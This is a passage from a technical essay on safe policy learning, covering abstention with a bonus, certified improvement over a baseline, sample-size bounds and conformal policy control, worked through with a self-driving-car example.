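More experts can still reduce the lowest achievable loss. In Mao's experiments the experts were models of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 73.3% with one large expert to 77.1% when a small one was added and 78.7% when a medium one was added too. When each expert also had a fee, the figures were 73.7%, 76.3% and 76.4%, so the third expert raised accuracy by less than the variation between runs.

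These results rely on data sets in which every image has a correct label, so the training program can calculate the loss for every option. But when a car slows down, we can't observe what would have happened at full speed.

### Abstaining where good policies differ

*Policy Learning with Abstention* deals with records of this one-sided kind. Its main algorithm assumes two possible actions and known action probabilities:

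1. Split the records into two halves. On the first half, find the policy in Π with the highest estimated value, the leader.
2. Keep every policy whose estimated value is close to the leader's. The allowed gap is narrower for a policy that seldom differs from the leader, since fewer records can then distort the comparison.
3. Turn each remaining policy into an abstaining one, which acts where it agrees with the leader and abstains elsewhere.
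4. On the second half, choose the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value.

These abstentions come from a single rival policy chosen using fresh data, unlike those under the unanimity rule. The rival only has to perform nearly as well as the leader, whereas policies stay in the version space by matching the demonstrator.

In step 4, an abstention earns the average of the two actions' outcomes, as if the car had tossed a coin, plus a bonus p. Without the bonus, the regret compared with the best policy in Π can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. With it, the regret is at most of order

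d·log(n/d) / (κ²·p·n),

where d is the VC dimension of Π and the term for the confidence level is left out.

Let Δ be the largest fraction of situations in which any two remaining policies disagree, and let α² be roughly d·log(n/d)/n. Two policies can differ in value only because of situations where they act differently, and only those situations add noise to the comparison. The remaining policies are therefore all within about α√Δ/κ of the best one.

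At least one of them disagrees with the leader in Δ/2 of situations or more, since otherwise no two could disagree in Δ. Wherever they disagree, one keeps speed and the other slows down, so the average of their outcomes is the same as for a coin toss. By abstaining there, the car earns the average of two nearly optimal values plus a bonus of at least pΔ/2. Its regret is then at most about

α√Δ/κ − pΔ/2.

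The first term is small when the good policies hardly differ, and the bonus makes up for the uncertainty when they differ a lot. The worst case lies in between, at √Δ = α/(κp), where the total is α²/(2κ²p), which is of order 1/(pn) up to logarithms. With p = 0, nothing offsets the first term, and at Δ = 1 that term is α/κ, which is of order 1/√n.

For example, about 1.2 million records give α = 0.01 when d is 10 and the confidence is 95%. With κ = 0.5 and all unknown constants set to 1, the regret bound is 2% without a bonus and 0.4% with a bonus of p = 5%. A bonus of 0.5% lowers the bound only to 1.75%, because the largest possible disagreement then still adds more to the bound than the bonus subtracts.

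### Whether the bonus is real

Part of this improvement comes from the scoring. The better action beats a coin toss by half the difference between the two expected outcomes, so abstaining scores higher than either action whenever that difference is below 2p. With p = 5%, the algorithm may abstain even if it knows that one action is nine points better.

The regret bound also holds for the learned policy and the baseline together if the baseline beats a coin toss by at least p where the policy abstains. Suppose p is five percentage points, the policy abstains in 20% of situations, and the baseline does three points worse than a coin toss in them. The real regret can then exceed the bound by 0.2 × (5 + 3), or 1.6 percentage points. A car that tosses a coin when it abstains still has a regret of order 1/√n at most, so its rate is no worse than that of ordinary policy learning.

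The bonus is easier to justify if the designer knows that the two actions' expected outcomes always differ by at least h. The better action then beats a coin toss by at least h/2, so a bonus of p = h/2 is achievable. The learner uses a third part of the data to choose actions in the situations where it abstained. If any two policies in Π differ in at most D situations, *Policy Learning with Abstention* proves that the final policy, which never abstains, has a regret of order 1/n. This holds even if Π doesn't contain the best possible policy.

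Another reason for the bonus is to protect against outcomes changing after the data were collected, for instance because the car gets new tyres. If the change can shift the two actions' outcomes by a total of r, it can lower the value of a chosen action by r but the value of a coin toss by only r/2. Maximising the worst-case value is then the same as maximising the score with p = r/2. This equivalence requires the mix of situations to stay the same, so it does not cover driving on ice for the first time.

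When the drivers' action probabilities are unknown, the learner can estimate them and combine the estimates with a second model that predicts outcomes. The resulting error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so neither model has to be very accurate. If both errors shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/4), the 1/(pn) rate still holds.

### Letting the baseline fill the gaps

Safe policy improvement means replacing a baseline only with a policy that is very probably better. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed testing the learned policy as a whole on held-out data and keeping the baseline if the policy fails. This test can reject a policy that is better than the baseline in some conditions. Suppose a learned policy improves the average outcome by five points on the 60% of drives that are dry and lowers it by eight points on the rest. Overall it is 0.2 points worse, so it should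 fail the test, even though using it only on dry drives would improve the overall average by three points.

Laroche and colleagues (2019) fall back on the baseline only where confidence is low, for instance where the data contain too few examples of an action. This keeps the gain on dry roads when wet roads are rare in the data, but it can also waste data. If 5,000 records cover 1,000 kinds of situation, with about five records of each, a rule that requires 20 would keep the baseline almost everywhere, even if the combined data from all wet bends clearly showed that slowing down earlier works better.

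The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* lies between these two. It learns an abstaining policy for each of several bonuses, starting with the smallest, and lets the baseline act wherever the policy abstains. It then tests each combination of policy and baseline on held-out data and returns the first whose lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. If none passes, it keeps the baseline. With five bonuses, each test can have an error rate of at most 1% if the total is to stay within 5%.

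Having the baseline act wherever the learned policy defers makes an improvement easier to certify, because records in which the combined policy and the baseline choose the same action cancel out. Suppose there are 1,000 test records, and the weighted outcome difference has a standard deviation of 1 wherever the two policies differ. A policy that departs from the baseline everywhere needs an estimated improvement of about 7.4 points to pass, while one that departs in a tenth of situations needs only 2.3. That smaller improvement still requires an average gain of 23 points in the situations where the policy departs, so it has to depart where doing so helps most.

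In the simulations, each case had five features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second action changed the outcome by 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so it helped in half of the cases and did harm in the other half. The data sets had 200 to 5,000 cases, and the probability of each action was between 0.1 and 0.9. The experiments varied either the noise variance, from 0.01 to 1, or the gap between the baseline and the best policy. The bonuses were 0, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Each setting was repeated 100 times according to the paper's main text, and 500 times according to its appendix.

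With 500 cases or fewer, the best method was to take the policy with the highest estimated value and test it as a whole. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found an improvement most often, and the policies it accepted had the largest average gains. It also beat two versions of Thomas and colleagues' method. The rate of wrong certifications stayed within the intended 5%, but the theory doesn't fully explain this, because the simulated outcomes weren't confined between 0 and 1 as the theorems assume, and the confidence bounds used a normal approximation.

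### How much data a certified improvement takes

*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies this question in a simple model with k equally common types of case and two treatments. The data contain n outcomes for each combination of type and treatment, with normally distributed noise of known size. A policy may abstain on some types, and a constant baseline, which gives every case the same treatment, acts on those types instead. The policy counts as improving if it beats the baseline whichever of the two treatments the baseline uses.

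Bastani and colleagues use "validator" to mean a mathematical function that checks an algorithm's answer against the truth, whereas SeqRejectron's validators are policies that stop the car. The function exists only in the definitions, because nobody in the model knows the truth. An algorithm may decline to answer, but its probability of giving a wrong answer must be at most δ.

Let σ bound the noise in one comparison of the two treatments. If the first treatment is better by at least τ for some type, and the second is better by at least τ for another, the number of outcomes needed per combination is at most

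8σ²·ln(2k/δ) / τ².

For 1,000 types with σ = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,120 outcomes per combination, or about 4.2 million in total. No algorithm can solve all such problems with fewer than σ²·ln(1/(6δ))/(2τ²) outcomes per combination, which is 16 here. Both bounds grow with σ²/τ², so halving the smallest benefit worth finding takes four times as much data. Where the true requirement falls between the two bounds remains quite uncertain.

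Finding the best policy is harder than finding an improving one because it requires the right treatment for every type. If the two treatments are equally good for even one type, no amount of data can show with confidence that neither is better. An improving policy can abstain on that type, or treat it either way, without losing anything.

Finding out only whether an improving policy exists can be easier still. If the first treatment were better for every type, the second would look better only through noise. When there are very many types and the second treatment looks better for more of them than noise would explain, this is evidence that it really is better for some, even if there is too little data to identify which. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which one outcome per combination is enough to prove that an improving policy exists when k is large enough, while the number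 of outcomes per combination needed to find such a policy keeps growing with k. The lower bound on the number needed to find one applies to algorithms that give a type the second treatment only if they also give it to every type with stronger evidence in its favour.

However, the proved growth is less than k^(1/16), which is a factor of only 2.4 for a million types. For a car fleet, a result like this could show that the baseline is too cautious on some roads without showing which ones. The fleet's operator should then keep the baseline and collect more data.

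### Capping departures from a safe policy

The methods so far replace the baseline's action outright in some situations. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how much more often a new policy may take each action than a safe one does. Let π₀ be the safe policy and π₁ a new policy that someone has optimised for performance. Their capped policy takes action a in situation s with probability proportional to

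min(π₁(a | s), β·π₀(a | s)).

With β = 1, this is the rescaled minimum that the copyright algorithm CP-Δ uses. A small enough β gives the safe policy, and a large enough β gives the new policy. In practice, the car can draw actions from π₁ until it accepts one, as in the smoother version of CP-k.

The method sets β with records from the safe policy, using an extension of conformal prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It uses held-out examples to determine the set's size and assumes that new cases resemble those examples. Conformal risk control extends this approach to other kinds of loss, but its standard form requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Prinster and colleagues remove that requirement and let the setting change the policy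 itself.

In the yellow-light example, suppose the safe policy brakes with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.5. There are 99 records from the safe policy, 90 of braking and nine of driving on. In one of the nine, the car entered the junction on red. That record has a loss of 1, and the others have a loss of 0. The designer accepts a risk of 5%. For each β, the learner weights every record by the capped policy's probability for the recorded action, divided by the safe policy's. It also adds an imaginary record with the largest possible weight and a loss of 1, because the next case might be the worst one.

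| β | Brakes | Drives on | Weight of a record of driving on | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 3.3% |
| 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 2.86 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 10.0% |

The learner starts with a small β and raises it until just before the estimated risk first exceeds 5%, which gives a cap of 1.67. Starting small matters when the estimates go up and down as β increases, because choosing the largest β with a low estimate would tend to select one whose risk was underestimated by chance.

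Prinster and colleagues prove that the capped policy's expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where α is now the accepted risk, B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the cap would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 6.9%. The safe policy must itself have a risk of at most α, and both policies must give positive probability to the same actions, which rules out most deterministic ones. The learner must know these probabilities, and the mix of situations must stay the same, so records from dry roads guarantee nothing on ice. Finally, the theorem uses exact weights. When data come from several rounds of an improving policy, these are too expensive to compute, and the experiments used estimates.

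In one experiment, a program chose which cases to add to its training data, with an accepted risk of 20% that it would choose a forbidden one. On three data sets, about robot arms, aircraft noise and health care use, the method kept the risk at this level while prediction errors fell, sometimes further than they did without the risk limit.

The other experiment used a small language model to search for high-scoring strings of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. The cap controlled this rate, and when the accepted risk was above 60%, the search did slightly better than it did without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Accepting that much risk is reasonable when an invalid string only wastes a trial, but the result is little evidence of how well the method would work at risk levels acceptable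 for a car.

Prinster and colleagues also tested the extended form of risk control on its own, using it to remove doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers. The method kept the share of false claims at or below the chosen level and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The test set a threshold for claims and did not control a policy.

### When a good average hides severe harm

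All these guarantees, like Rejectron's, hold only on average, so a policy certified as an improvement can still cause severe harm in rare situations. For example, a driving policy that gains one point on 99% of drives by saving a little time but loses 50 points on the other 1% is about half a point better on average. If the harm occurs only once in 10,000 decisions, a test set of 1,000 records has a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

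Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about individual decisions. They argue that an average is the natural measure for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, and that stronger guarantees need further assumptions or more conservative bounds. This is reasonable when every failure is about equally harmful, as with invalid strings, but much less convincing when a few passengers bear all the harm and the others save a minute.

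The cap on each action ensures that an action the safe policy never takes remains impossible, but the rescaling weakens this protection for actions it takes rarely. Suppose the safe policy takes an icy bend at full speed once in 10,000 times, and the new policy does so 99.9% of the time. With β = 1.67, the capped policy does so 14% of the time, because the two policies overlap so little that the rescaling is large. With a few hundred records, the imaginary worst-case record would rule out this cap, but with 30,000 it might not. If the car handed over to the safe policy after a rejected draw instead of drawing again, no action could become more than β + 1 times as likely as under the safe policy, and the probability of full speed would remain below 3 in 10,000. The designer would have to calibrate β again for this version.

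A designer can also set a separate, much lower limit for severe harm, or for each kind of road, but the amount of data required then becomes an obstacle. Even if the new policy acts exactly like the safe one, so that all weights are equal, the calculation needs at least 19 harm-free records to certify a risk of 5%, and at least 999,999 to certify a risk of one in a million. The designer also has to name the harm or the kind of road beforehand, whereas the Bayesian imitator's guarantee about things the demonstrator never does doesn't require anyone to name them.
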